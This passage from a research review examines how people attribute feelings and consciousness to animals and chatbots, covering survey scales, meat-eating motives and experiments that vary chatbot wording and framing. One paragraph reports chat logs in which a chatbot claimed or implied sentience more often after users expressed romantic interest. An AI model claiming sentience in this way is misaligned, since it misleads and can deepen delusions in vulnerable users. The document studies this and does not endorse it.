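With the first and last statements reverse-scored, the average was 5.77 out of 7. People with higher scores were less willing to support each of the six uses of animals in the survey, from experiments to entertainment, with correlations between −.46 and −.53. Pet owners scored no higher than other people.

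This is a much better measure of belief than of impression, because respondents haven't just met an animal that might have moved them. But only one of the four statements is about feelings. Someone who thinks animals suffer greatly but can't solve problems would get a middling score, as would someone who thinks the opposite. That may be partly why answers to the four statements weren't very consistent (Cronbach's alpha of .62).

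"Most animals" is also vague, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge. Most animal species are insects, but a respondent may well be thinking of dogs and horses. *Man's best friends* (Higgs, Bipin and Cassaday, 2020) therefore asked 317 people the same four questions about each of 12 animals. The averages ran from 4.22 for fish to 6.27 for chimpanzees, all above the neutral point of 4. Dogs averaged 6.12, level with dolphins. Respondents saw the 12 animals together, which invites them to rank the animals. Higgs and colleagues accept that this may have led people to vary their answers more.

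The scale needs rewriting before anyone can use it for chatbots. A chatbot is a computer program, so a respondent could agree with the last statement because it is literally true, and this would lower the chatbot's score just as a question about hunger would. The statement also assumes that programs lack awareness, which was uncontroversial in 1995 but which some respondents now doubt.

A newer questionnaire, the Beliefs About Animal Emotions Scale, includes a statement that animals' emotional displays are only behaviour and don't correspond to true emotional states. This comes close to asking people whether they take a behavioural cue as a sign of experience. *Reading between the whines*, a study of how people respond to difficult cats and dogs, quotes another statement from the scale, that a monkey feels a richer range of emotions than a lizard. Agreeing with it lowers a person's score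 for belief in animal emotions, even if they think both animals feel a great deal.

### Eating beef and rating cows

People's beliefs about a species may also depend on what they want to be true. Many people like meat but don't want to harm anything that has a mind. They can reduce this conflict by deciding that the animals they eat don't have much of a mind.

*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation in three studies. In the first, people attributed lesser mental capacities to animals they considered suitable for eating. That result alone could mean that people choose to eat animals they already think of as mindless. In the second, meat eaters who were reminded that meat involves animal suffering responded by denying minds to food animals. In the third, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards denied animals' minds more. *Revisiting the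 Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024) repeated the first two studies with large samples and supported their hypotheses, but it didn't repeat the third, which was the most direct test.

In an earlier experiment, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010, *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*) had people eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then judge a cow. Those who ate beef gave the cow a lower moral status. The effect on the mental states they attributed to the cow was only indirect. Eating beef reduced moral concern, and people with less moral concern attributed fewer of the mental states needed for suffering. Because the researchers chose who ate beef, they can conclude that eating it reduced concern, but not that reduced concern then lowered the ratings of the cow's mind.

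The ratings in these experiments changed because of the respondents' own situation. The animals' behaviour was the same, and respondents had learned nothing new about what cows can feel. In the dog and fish example, part of the dog's advantage may therefore come from readers eating fish but not dogs. Consistent with this, vegetarians and vegans in the study by Higgs and colleagues gave fish an average of 4.80, compared with 4.07 among everyone else. Fish was the only animal for which the difference survived a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But people who think that fish can suffer may also be more likely to stop eating them.

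Similar motives could affect ratings of chatbots. People have a reason to think that a companion app they rely on for comfort cares, or that a customer-service bot they abuse doesn't mind. Researchers could test this by having a random half of the participants order a chatbot to do something degrading before everyone rates it. They should also repeat the ratings a week later, because none of the meat results described here shows whether people's beliefs had changed lastingly or whether they said what was convenient just before eating.

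### Giving a chatbot's words to a fish

The dog and fish example works because both animals can stay away from a shock. A fish and a chatbot have very little behaviour in common. Here are some more invented ratings of how much each one feels:

| | Ordinary behaviour | Stays away from a shock | Says "That upsets me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 4 | – |
| Chatbot | 1 | – | 5 |

The chatbot's words add 4 points and the fish's avoidance adds 2. Words may be a stronger cue than avoidance, or people may respond more to anything a chatbot does. The empty cells make it impossible to tell which, and asking more people wouldn't help.

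One solution is to compare beings that can behave in the same way. A person and a chatbot can send the same message, and a dog and a robot can both whimper and back away. Another solution is to describe the behaviour so generally that it fits both beings, for example by saying that a fish and a chatbot each give up a reward to avoid a particular outcome. But readers will imagine food for the fish and perhaps a number in a computer's memory for the chatbot, so they won't picture the same behaviour even when the wording is identical.

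The same words may not be equally good evidence of feeling when they come from different sources. A chatbot learned to write "That upsets me" from text by people who were upset, so it could produce the sentence whether or not it felt anything. A parrot that said the same thing would raise a similar doubt. Readers who give the words more weight when a person writes them may therefore be reasoning well.

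"Kind" also covers many more differences between a fish and a chatbot than between a dog and a fish. Dogs and fish are both living animals with brains, whereas a chatbot isn't alive, has no body, runs on digital hardware and belongs to a company. An overall difference in ratings between a fish and a chatbot wouldn't show which of these mattered. Some respondents, for instance, may give every chatbot a zero, whatever it says, because they think no digital system could feel anything.

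### The double bias

In *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary people have a "double bias", attributing too little consciousness to many animals, despite evidence from behaviour and the nervous system, and too much to chatbots, which have no body or senses. The paper is theoretical and reports no new data.

Chiarella and colleagues state that the public attributes little consciousness to animals, but they support this with three papers in which scientists discuss pain in fish or the welfare of crustaceans. Those papers are about what researchers should conclude, not what the public thinks. Chiarella and colleagues also cite surveys, including one of the Finnish population, for the narrower claim that people attribute less consciousness to fish than to mammals. That claim is well supported, and the ratings collected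 by Higgs and colleagues show the same order, but it doesn't establish that people attribute little consciousness to fish.

In *Does picture background matter?*, a survey of 1,019 people about pig farming, 86% said pigs could surely or probably experience emotions, but only 57.8% agreed that pigs are conscious of what is happening to them. Under-attribution may therefore be more common when a question mentions consciousness than when it mentions emotions.

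For chatbots, Chiarella and colleagues rely on Colombatto and Fleming's finding that most Americans attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, but that majority includes everyone who answered above the lowest point on the scale. They also mention the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, but he was one person, and Google rejected his claim.

Some results suggest that people attribute less experience to machines than to animals. Gray and colleagues put animals and the robot Kismet on the same scale, and Kismet scored lower on experience than a frog. But Kismet only babbled, so its score is weak evidence about fluent chatbots.

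Comparing chatbots with animals means comparing different surveys, so their scores are hard to compare directly. Fish scored 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is 54% of the way up, and ChatGPT averaged 25.6 on a scale from 1 to 100, which is 25% of the way up. The fish score combines feeling with thinking and awareness, while the ChatGPT score is for conscious experience alone. A person with no opinion about fish could also choose the neutral 4, which is halfway up, whereas the ChatGPT scale had no point labelled as neutral. The respondents differed too. Higgs and colleagues recruited through friends, family and social media, and about a quarter of their sample had trained as scientists.

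The pig survey allows a safer comparison, because the gap remains even after counting unsure answers as belief in AI sentience. In the AIMS survey, 57.8% of people either said that some existing AI was sentient or were not sure, well below the 86% in the pig survey who thought that pigs surely or probably have emotions. The surveys differ in sample and wording, but those differences would have to shift the results a lot to reverse the order.

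This is compatible with the double bias, since people could rate pigs above chatbots and still rate pigs too low and chatbots too high. But to show that a rating is too low, researchers need to know what it should have been. Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Changing minds about minds*, point out that ordinary rating scales have no correct answer, because no fact about pigs corresponds to a 5 out of 7. Chiarella and colleagues say they are not judging which beings are conscious. Yet calling the public's ratings of chatbots too high assumes that lacking a body and senses counts heavily against having experiences, and philosophers disagree about that.

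Leach and colleagues found a way to test for one kind of error without settling what pigs feel. They asked people how certain they were, from 0 to 100, that pigs had each of 16 capacities, such as empathy and planning. People then received a hint that pigs did or did not have the capacity, knowing that each hint had a two-thirds chance of being right. Finally, they gave their certainty again. Someone who starts at 60 and receives a positive hint should move to

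(0.60 × 2/3) / (0.60 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3) = 0.75

or 75 out of 100. After a negative hint, she should fall to about 43.

Across five studies with 2,417 participants, people changed their beliefs too little after hints that animals had a capacity and too much after hints that they didn't. The error was smaller when the questions were about humans. This is good evidence that people respond too sceptically to information about animal minds, but it doesn't show that their beliefs were too low to begin with. In the first study, meat eaters started with an average certainty of 62, and vegetarians and vegans with 68.

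Vegetarians and vegans made much the same error as meat eaters. This is some evidence against the idea that people doubt animal minds mainly because they want to eat animals, although people who don't eat meat may have other reasons to think humans are special.

This test would be difficult to repeat for experience in chatbots. Participants would have to accept that a hint such as "this chatbot can feel joy" had a known chance of being right, and anyone who knows that scientists have no agreed test for this would have good reason to doubt that.

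The low scores for animals and high scores for chatbots behind the double bias could also reflect a difference between belief and impression. The Belief in Animal Mind scale measures people's general views without an encounter with an animal, whereas in some chatbot experiments people give ratings just after reading a chatbot's words. Chiarella and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that people readily see mental states in an animal while interacting with it, then withdraw that judgement when they reflect.

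### Language as a gate

To explain the double bias, Chiarella and colleagues propose a "gate effect", in which people look for signs of a mind that can report and reason, such as language, reflection on one's own thoughts and self-recognition. If people find such signs, they readily attribute experience too. If they don't, they discount evidence of feeling, such as an octopus nursing a wound. On this account, people would attribute experience more readily to a chatbot that writes "I might be wrong" than to the octopus.

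People often attribute feelings to animals while denying that they can think. In the pig survey, 86% agreed that pigs have emotions but only 46% that they can solve problems, so at least 40% agreed with the first statement but not the second. *Animal Awareness. Current Perceptions and Historical Perspective* describes an older survey in which people thought humans and animals were more likely to be alike in emotion than in intellect. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal found the same tendency across several studies, with people attributing sensing and feeling to a wider range of animals than they did memory, foresight or morality.

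Chiarella and colleagues could reply that the condition is easy to meet, since they write that "minimal" signals are enough. Perhaps a pig that comes when called by name already meets it. But unless they say in advance which signals count, one could claim that any animal to which people attribute feelings has given such a signal.

Similarity to humans might explain the same results without language acting as a gate that controls how much other evidence counts. A chatbot resembles people in its language, and a chimpanzee in its face and hands. Each resemblance might simply add to the rating, with language adding a great deal. In the same ratings by Higgs and colleagues, parrots averaged 5.29, compared with 4.79 for pigeons and 4.77 for chickens. Parrots' ability to talk may have raised their ratings, but so may their reputation for cleverness and their popularity as pets.

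It is also unclear whether the same people make both errors. *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors* summarises research in which belief in animal emotions had little or no relationship with a tendency to attribute human qualities to non-living objects. How someone sees animals may therefore be a poor predictor of how they see chatbots.

### An octopus and a chatbot

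Chiarella and colleagues suggest estimating how much weight people give to different types of sign by changing what descriptions emphasise and measuring how ratings shift. One description might emphasise an octopus's distress, and another the way a chatbot tells a story about itself. The paper recommends that researchers publish their planned changes and their assumptions about the weights beforehand, so that they can't adjust them to suit the results.

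If the survey described only an octopus showing distress and a chatbot describing itself, the sign and the kind of being would change together. The chatbot could get a higher rating because self-description impressed readers more than distress, or because they had a higher opinion of chatbots than of octopuses. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to describe each being showing each sign.

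They could do this with signs that don't require language. The paper draws on a framework by the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues that describes animal consciousness along five dimensions, including the richness of an animal's likes and dislikes and its sense of self. For the first, a description could say that the being gives up a reward to avoid a certain outcome. For the second, it could say that the being can tell its own past actions from another's. Each sign would be present or absent for both the octopus and the chatbot, making eight versions. Suppose readers rate how likely it is that the being has feelings, from 0 to 10, with these invented averages:

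| | Doesn't give up the reward | Gives up the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus, can't recognise its own actions | 3 | 4 |
| Octopus, recognises its own actions | 4 | 7 |
| Chatbot, can't recognise its own actions | 1 | 2 |
| Chatbot, recognises its own actions | 3 | 6 |

If each sign only added points, the octopus with both would get 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the chatbot with both would get 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but they get 7 and 6. Giving up the reward adds 1 point for a being that can't recognise its own actions and 3 points for one that can, as the gate effect predicts. The extra 2 points are the same for both beings, so the gate would work the same way for animals and machines. If beings that recognise their own actions got higher ratings but not the extra 2 points, people would value signs of self-awareness without using them as a gate.

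The experiment would leave out language, which Chiarella and colleagues think contributes most to making chatbots seem to have minds. Researchers could have a person and a chatbot write the same messages, but an octopus can't write. The paper also suggests interactive versions. Participants might watch an octopus in a tank and then chat with a chatbot, but the two encounters would differ in so many ways that researchers could not tell which sign had changed the ratings.

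## Changing what the chatbot says

Researchers can control every word a chatbot says, whereas they can't script the behavior of an animal such as an octopus. They can therefore keep the chatbot and its description the same, change only what it says, and randomly assign participants to the different versions.

Roboticists had already run similar experiments, varying robots' faces and manners. In *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013), the same robot took the blood pressure of 30 people three times each. Its screen showed a humanlike face, a silver face or just the words "healthcare robot". People rated it higher on both experience and agency with the humanlike face than with no face. The questionnaire asked how far they "believe" the robot has each capacity, so appearance can affect answers even when a question uses that word. Some people may also have assumed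 that a robot with a face ran cleverer software.

Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Mind Perception in HRI*, showed 146 people videos of the robot Pepper behaving in two of three styles, friendly, neutral or authoritarian. Viewers had to choose which style had more of each of 18 mental capacities. Of those who compared friendly with neutral, 82% chose friendly for consciousness. But viewers had to pick one even if they thought neither was conscious, and 88% picked friendly for hunger. The styles also differed in eye colour, gaze, gestures, voice and wording, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

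### Ninety-nine passages from Claude

The South Korean survey that Kang and Kim describe examined which features of a chatbot's text affect how conscious it seems. In *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (2025), Kang, Yun and colleagues generated 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, and selected 99 passages. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and expressing a distinct point of view. Then 123 adults read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and rated the consciousness they perceived in each passage, also from 1 to 5. They knew that an AI had written the text.

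The researchers fitted a separate equation to each person's 99 ratings:

rating = starting level + (weight 1 × self-reflection) + … + (weight 8 × point of view) + error

A weight of 0.5 for emotionality means that a respondent's rating of how conscious the chatbot seems rises by half a point for each extra point of emotionality, if the other seven features stay the same. The eight features together predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 respondents. Among these 82, self-reflection significantly raised the ratings of 39 people and emotionality, the expression of the chatbot's own feelings, raised those of 35, while knowledge lowered the ratings of 39. Empathy, the understanding of someone else's feelings, generally made little difference.

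Fitting a separate equation for each person was a good decision because fluency raised some people's ratings and lowered others', and an average across everyone could have hidden both effects.

All 99 passages came from the same system, so a respondent who knew this and reported only her settled belief about that system would have given every passage the same rating. People whose ratings varied with the wording must have been reporting how each passage struck them, or how strongly it suggested consciousness.

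The other 41 respondents may have relied on different features or clicked at random. This group would also include anyone who was certain that software is never conscious and answered 1 every time, because the equation can't explain ratings that don't vary. The figures of 39 and 35 therefore exclude any such people.

### Features that occur together

Claude wrote the passages and the researchers selected them, so the features were not randomly assigned. A passage with a lot of self-reflection may also have been more emotional, more personal or more surprising. A regression can separate the effects of these features only by using passages that have more of one without more of the others.

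Suppose a reader rates 20 passages. Nine contain both self-reflection and emotion, and she rates each of them 4. Nine contain neither, and she rates each of them 2. One contains only self-reflection and gets 3.5, and one contains only emotion and gets 2.5. The regression estimates that self-reflection adds 1.5 points and emotion adds 0.5. If the last two ratings were swapped, perhaps because the emotional passage included a good joke, the estimates would swap too. The other 18 passages show that the two features together add 2 points, but not how much each one adds.

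Kang and colleagues checked for overlap by calculating each feature's variance inflation factor, which measures how much its overlap with the other features increases the uncertainty about its weight. They accepted values below 10. At 10, the other features would account for 90% of the variation in a feature. The factor in the example with 20 passages is only 2.8, so it would pass. Passing this check therefore doesn't make the weights trustworthy, although their 99 passages probably included more than two useful exceptions.

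The definition of emotionality is also a problem, because it begins with "Experience subjective feelings" and only then mentions expressing emotions. A researcher who followed it literally would have to judge whether the chatbot seemed to feel something, which is very close to what the respondents were judging. The weight for emotionality would then partly show that researchers and respondents had similar impressions. Counting the sentences in which the chatbot says it has an emotion would be safer.

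The scoring may also have been imprecise. The paper describes a procedure for settling disagreements of more than 4 points, which can't occur on a scale from 1 to 5. Taking the median of three scores would have limited the effect of one outlying score.

After the 99 passages, respondents rated the overall likelihood that Claude 3 Opus has subjective consciousness. Only 9% chose 1, the bottom of the scale, and 46% chose 4 or 5. That is much more belief than the American surveys found, but the respondents had just spent a long time looking for consciousness in Claude's most striking remarks. Anyone who had given dozens of 4s might also have felt odd finishing with a 1. Differences in country, sample and scale could have contributed too. Asking a random half of the respondents this question before they saw any passages would have shown how much the reading changed their answers.

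Kang and Kim later had nine language models each rate the same passages 30 times, and matched each set of ratings to one of seven groups of human respondents with similar weights. Of the 270 sets, 268 matched the same group, in which self-reflection strongly raised ratings. Random weights matched that group only 13% of the time, so the matching procedure doesn't explain the result.

Testing a questionnaire on language models instead of people would therefore miss most of the variety in human responses. The models' agreement only weakly supports the importance of self-reflection, since they read the same passages with the same overlaps. The models' instructions also drew attention to reflection, emotion and conscious experience, and Kang and Kim did not test instructions without this emphasis.

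### "I found" and "the system found"

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) changed much less of what the chatbot said and controlled the change much better. They analysed data from 1,485 American adults who had sent 20 ready-made questions about topics such as cooking and medication to what looked like a chatbot. Everyone got the same answers, except that each answer began "Here's what I found" for a random half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest. Half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

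Afterwards, people rated the system on five scales, including machine-like to humanlike and unconscious to conscious. The voice raised the total score by about half a point out of 25. On the individual scales, the voice made the system seem more humanlike and more competent, though neither effect remained significant once the researchers adjusted for education, race and gender. They found no effect of the voice or the word "I" on the consciousness scale.

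This is good evidence that "I" in a stock phrase has very little effect, because the study was large enough to detect a small effect of voice. It is much weaker evidence about first-person language in general. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped reading a phrase they saw 20 times. "Here's what I found" also doesn't attribute feelings to the machine, as "I feel sad" would.

Some people would probably have given the same answer whatever the system had written. Cohn and colleagues analysed 400 explanations of why the system did or didn't seem like a real person. In 106 of them, people cited general convictions about what technology can or can't be, such as that no machine could ever imitate a person.

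### A chatbot that blames itself

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot make much stronger claims in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*. In their experiment, 244 people labelled pictures with a chatbot, which got the first 12 right and the last 8 wrong. It then apologised and blamed its working conditions, including dust, poor cooling and long hours. It reported the facts plainly in half of the conversations, while in the other half it expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness, and called the dust frustrating and disgusting. The researchers also varied whether it used emojis and whether it was called "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002". They told everyone that it was an AI.

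People rated how much the chatbot "exhibited" seven attributes, including consciousness, free will, beliefs and the ability to experience emotions. The emotional wording raised the average rating from 2.70 to 4.14 out of 7. This effect was more than three times as large as that of either the emojis or the human name and picture.

Li and colleagues used these ratings only as a manipulation check, to confirm that the chatbot seemed more humanlike. That was wise, because the ratings are hard to interpret as participants' beliefs about whether the chatbot has experiences. An actor can exhibit grief without feeling it, and a participant could give the chatbot a high score for emotion because it talked about emotion so much. The average also combines ratings of the chatbot's consciousness with ratings of its intentions and beliefs.

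Researchers can also vary the seemingly private "thinking" that some chatbots display before they reply. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking or thinking that emphasised expertise. The display affected how empathetic the chatbot seemed. Like the users Cao and colleagues interviewed, a person could find the chatbot empathetic while believing that it felt nothing.

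None of these experiments included a chatbot that denied having feelings. Such a version would be valuable, but only alongside one that didn't mention feelings at all. Here are some invented averages on scales from 0 to 10:

| | "It seemed to have feelings" | "I believe it has feelings" |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it feels sad | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Doesn't mention feelings | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Says that it has no feelings | 4.2 | 1.2 |

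Compared with the middle row, claiming feelings raised belief by just 0.2 points, while denying them lowered it by 0.8. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would find a 1-point difference and might conclude that claiming feelings is persuasive. The claim mostly affected the impression of a mind. The denial also strengthened that impression slightly. This could happen in a real survey, because a chatbot that carefully explains why it has no feelings is displaying self-reflection, which raised many people's ratings in the Korean survey.

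### Live conversations

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tracked 14 humanlike behaviours and found that most of them first appeared only after several exchanges. In a separate study with 1,101 people, their measurements of these behaviours predicted how humanlike the chatbot seemed to users. An experiment in which each question gets a single reply would therefore miss many of the cues that people normally encounter.

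In a free conversation, however, what the chatbot says depends on the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations in which every user came to treat the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. If people whose chatbots claimed feelings believed in those feelings more, their belief might have prompted the claims.

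Random assignment solves this problem, unless researchers then sort people by how often their own chatbot claimed to feel something.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The study varied only whether people talked with a chatbot, so it can't show which of Replika's words had an effect. The researchers also averaged answers to 22 questions about experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness into one score. That score doesn't separate the chatbot's perceived ability to feel from its perceived ability to think, or the impression of a mind from belief in one.

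Guingrich and Graziano found that people in their control group attributed some mental states to the word games. They suggest that these participants may have treated a game as an opponent. Some may also have avoided the bottom of the scale out of habit. So part of Replika's score was probably unrelated to what the chatbot said.

People who began the study wanting company attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika (a correlation of .40), but not to the word games (.07). Unlike in Jacobs's survey, loneliness didn't predict how humanlike people found either one. The researchers didn't assign anyone to want company, so the .40 correlation could have other explanations, as any correlation could.

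### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed a chatbot's behaviour and measured impression and belief separately. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At its most relationship-seeking, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived through things and showed interest in the user, while at its least it was cold and formal. The method let them set the strength of this behaviour, and users couldn't easily change it through conversation.

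Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth. Participants had short conversations with it every weekday for four weeks. At the end, the researchers asked them whether AI seems conscious when people interact with it. They also asked whether AI actually is conscious, using five questions that covered emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. Users of the warmer versions scored 11.0 points higher on the first measure than users of the colder ones, and 4.9 points higher on the second. Most participants still believed that AI is not actually conscious.

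Some of the 4.9 points may reflect a stronger impression rather than a change in belief. If the "seems" answers reflect impression and belief in the proportions 80 to 20, and the "is" answers in the proportions 20 to 80, as in the first invented example, the two results imply that the impression rose by about 13.0 points and belief by about 2.9. If belief didn't change at all, the "is" answers must reflect the impression 45% as strongly as the "seems" answers do. That isn't impossible, but these results are still the best evidence here that a chatbot's manner can change what people believe about it as well as their impression of it.

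The experiment can't show which part of that manner was responsible, because the warm chatbot's jokes, emotions and claims about its life all increased together. The 11.0-point gap is between the warm and cold versions, so some of it may have arisen because the cold chatbot seemed less conscious than usual.

In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and completed a final survey a month later. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their belief (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations are necessary to change beliefs about AI in general. But the daily users had also talked to the chatbot much more recently when surveyed. A single conversation might change beliefs briefly, and the effect of a month of conversations might also fade after they stop. Surveying both groups on the day of their last conversation and again a month later would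 separate the effect of the number of conversations from the effect of the time since the last one.

All these studies ask people directly about the chatbot's mind, which may itself suggest that it has one. Comșa suggests letting people interact with an unfamiliar AI in a shared environment and seeing whether they describe it as conscious unprompted. This would reduce demand effects, but researchers would still have to find out what people meant, as with the owners who wrote that their robot dog wanted its ball.

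### Swayed by the words or reasoning from them

When a sentence such as "I feel sad" raises ratings, it shows that people's answers depend on the wording. It doesn't show that they made a mistake. One reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has feelings, and that a chatbot with feelings would be twice as likely to write the sentence as one without. After reading it, she should raise her estimate to

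(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Another reader thinks a chatbot's words are no evidence at all, but the sentence moves him and he marks 18 instead of 10. Their answers are identical.

Peters notes that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, so by their standards the first reader gives the sentence too much weight. But the first reader is still reasoning from what she takes to be evidence, and the second reader isn't. Experiments on readers can't establish whether a chatbot's statements about itself are evidence of consciousness.

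Researchers can partly separate the impression of a mind from belief in experience by varying what prompts the chatbot's sentence. In one version, the chatbot writes "I feel sad" unprompted. In another, the user first types "Tell me that you feel sad", and the chatbot obeys. The second version is very weak evidence of feelings, because a chatbot without feelings would obey too. If belief rises by 8 points out of 100 in the first version and 1 point in the second, readers are probably taking the source of the words into account. If it rises by 8 in both, they are probably reacting to the sentence itself.

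A sentence that the chatbot was asked to write is also less touching, so the researchers would need to measure how sad the chatbot seems as well as whether people believe it has experiences. The clearest result would be a requested sentence that made the chatbot seem as sad as an unrequested one did, but didn't change people's belief about whether it has experiences.

### One sentence, many transcripts

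The Korean survey used many passages but didn't control which features occurred together. Li and colleagues controlled the cues but used one basic story about a chatbot's mistakes. A better experiment would control the cues across many different passages.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is about to delete their conversation. The researchers write three replies:

- "All right. I feel sad about that."
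- "All right. That is a sad moment."
- "All right. That is a quick job."

The replies are almost equally long. The second mentions sadness without claiming to feel it, so the difference in results between the first two is closer to the effect of the claim alone. Before the experiment, a separate group of readers should rate the replies for warmth, fluency and naturalness. If they rate the first reply as much warmer than the second, warmth is still a confound and the researchers need to rewrite one of the two.

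Researchers testing whether a chatbot's claim of sadness changes participants' ratings of it should use many conversations, each shown with and without the claim. The claim might raise ratings by 2 points in a conversation about deleting the chatbot, because deletion resembles death, but have no effect in one about train times. If researchers used only the first conversation, they would report a 2-point effect for claims of sadness in general, and recruiting more participants wouldn't correct the error.

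If each person reads one version of one transcript, the standard error of the average effect of one sentence compared with another is

√(T² / k + 4P² / N)

Here T is how much the true effect varies between transcripts, k is the number of transcripts, P is how much individual ratings vary, and N is the number of people, split equally between the two versions. Suppose T is 0.8 points, P is 2.5 points and 1,000 people take part. With one transcript the standard error is 0.82, so the researchers could easily miss an average effect of 0.6 points. With 16 transcripts it falls to 0.25, and they would probably detect the effect. Showing a single transcript to a million people would only reduce the standard error to 0.80.

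## Changing what people are told about the chatbot

A chatbot that writes "I feel sad" can raise people's ratings of its feelings, and an advertisement that calls it a friend might raise them too. To measure the effect of information about a chatbot, researchers tell randomly assigned groups different things about it and show every group the same chatbot behaviour, or none.

### Machine, tool or companion

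For their first study in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 US adults who knew little about AI. Three groups each watched a different video, up to five minutes long, about language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A fourth group watched nothing. The "machine" video explained that language models write by repeatedly predicting the next word, the "tool" video gave tips on using them, and the "companion" video compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". All four groups then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

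Factor analysis sorted the 40 capacities into three groups, with these average ratings:

| | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional", such as feeling happy and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by 0.53 points each and left the physiological ratings unchanged. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* that the companion portrayal raised ratings, and a follow-up with 604 new people in August 2025 replicated the increase.

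Nobody in the first study talked with a chatbot, so the rise can't come from the impression a conversation made. It may not be a change in belief either, because viewers were told to answer from their prior experience and "what you just learned in the video". Someone who had just heard that language models care about people could repeat that claim without accepting it.

To check whether people were only repeating the video, Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities it mentioned. The rise remained, so viewers must have gone beyond the video's exact claims. They may still not have believed what they reported, because anyone who guessed that the researchers wanted high ratings would have raised the other answers too. Physiological ratings did not change, but this is only weak evidence against such guessing, because few people would credit software with bodily needs just to please a researcher.

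Researchers could estimate how much guessing matters by telling a random half of each group that they expect high ratings and the other half that they expect low ones. If this hint changed the average rating by only 0.1 points, guessing would be unlikely to explain a rise of 0.53.

The word "emotional" is also misleading, because that group of capacities included free will, thoughts, intentions and beliefs. Before the study, the researchers tried a longer list on eight people, who found that it had too many items about sensing and feeling. The researchers then dropped six of them, including pain and guilt. The only "emotional" capacities in the follow-up were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, none of which is a feeling. The follow-up therefore confirms that the companion video leads people to credit language models with more of a mind, but it didn't retest whether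 people credit them with more feeling.

The machine video did affect viewers, who felt more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing. In the follow-up, participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI that sometimes contradicted itself. People who had seen the machine video went along with the AI's contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. But the video could lower the average emotional rating by at most about 0.6 points, because that average was 1.62 in the comparison groups on a scale that starts at 1.

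### News stories that made no difference

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. The study varied whether a news story described the technology in human or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor made no difference to the ratings. People rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, though not above adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

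The companion video had an effect and the metaphors did not, perhaps because a metaphor in a news story is a much weaker message than five minutes on how language models care about people. Readers may also have skimmed past the metaphors, and Stone's abstract mentions no test of whether they noticed them. If half the sample read each version, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

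In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. One version referred to how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". To check whether the experiment could detect a change at all, they had another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

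The researchers compared 13 opinions before and after reading, on matters such as who is responsible when AI causes harm. They used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are if the wording makes a difference with how likely they are if it doesn't. For 12 of the 13 opinions, the results favoured no difference. The warnings, by contrast, clearly worsened people's opinion of AI's effect on society. They also seemed to reduce confidence in safety testing, but the questions on testing were different before and after reading, which may explain some of the change.

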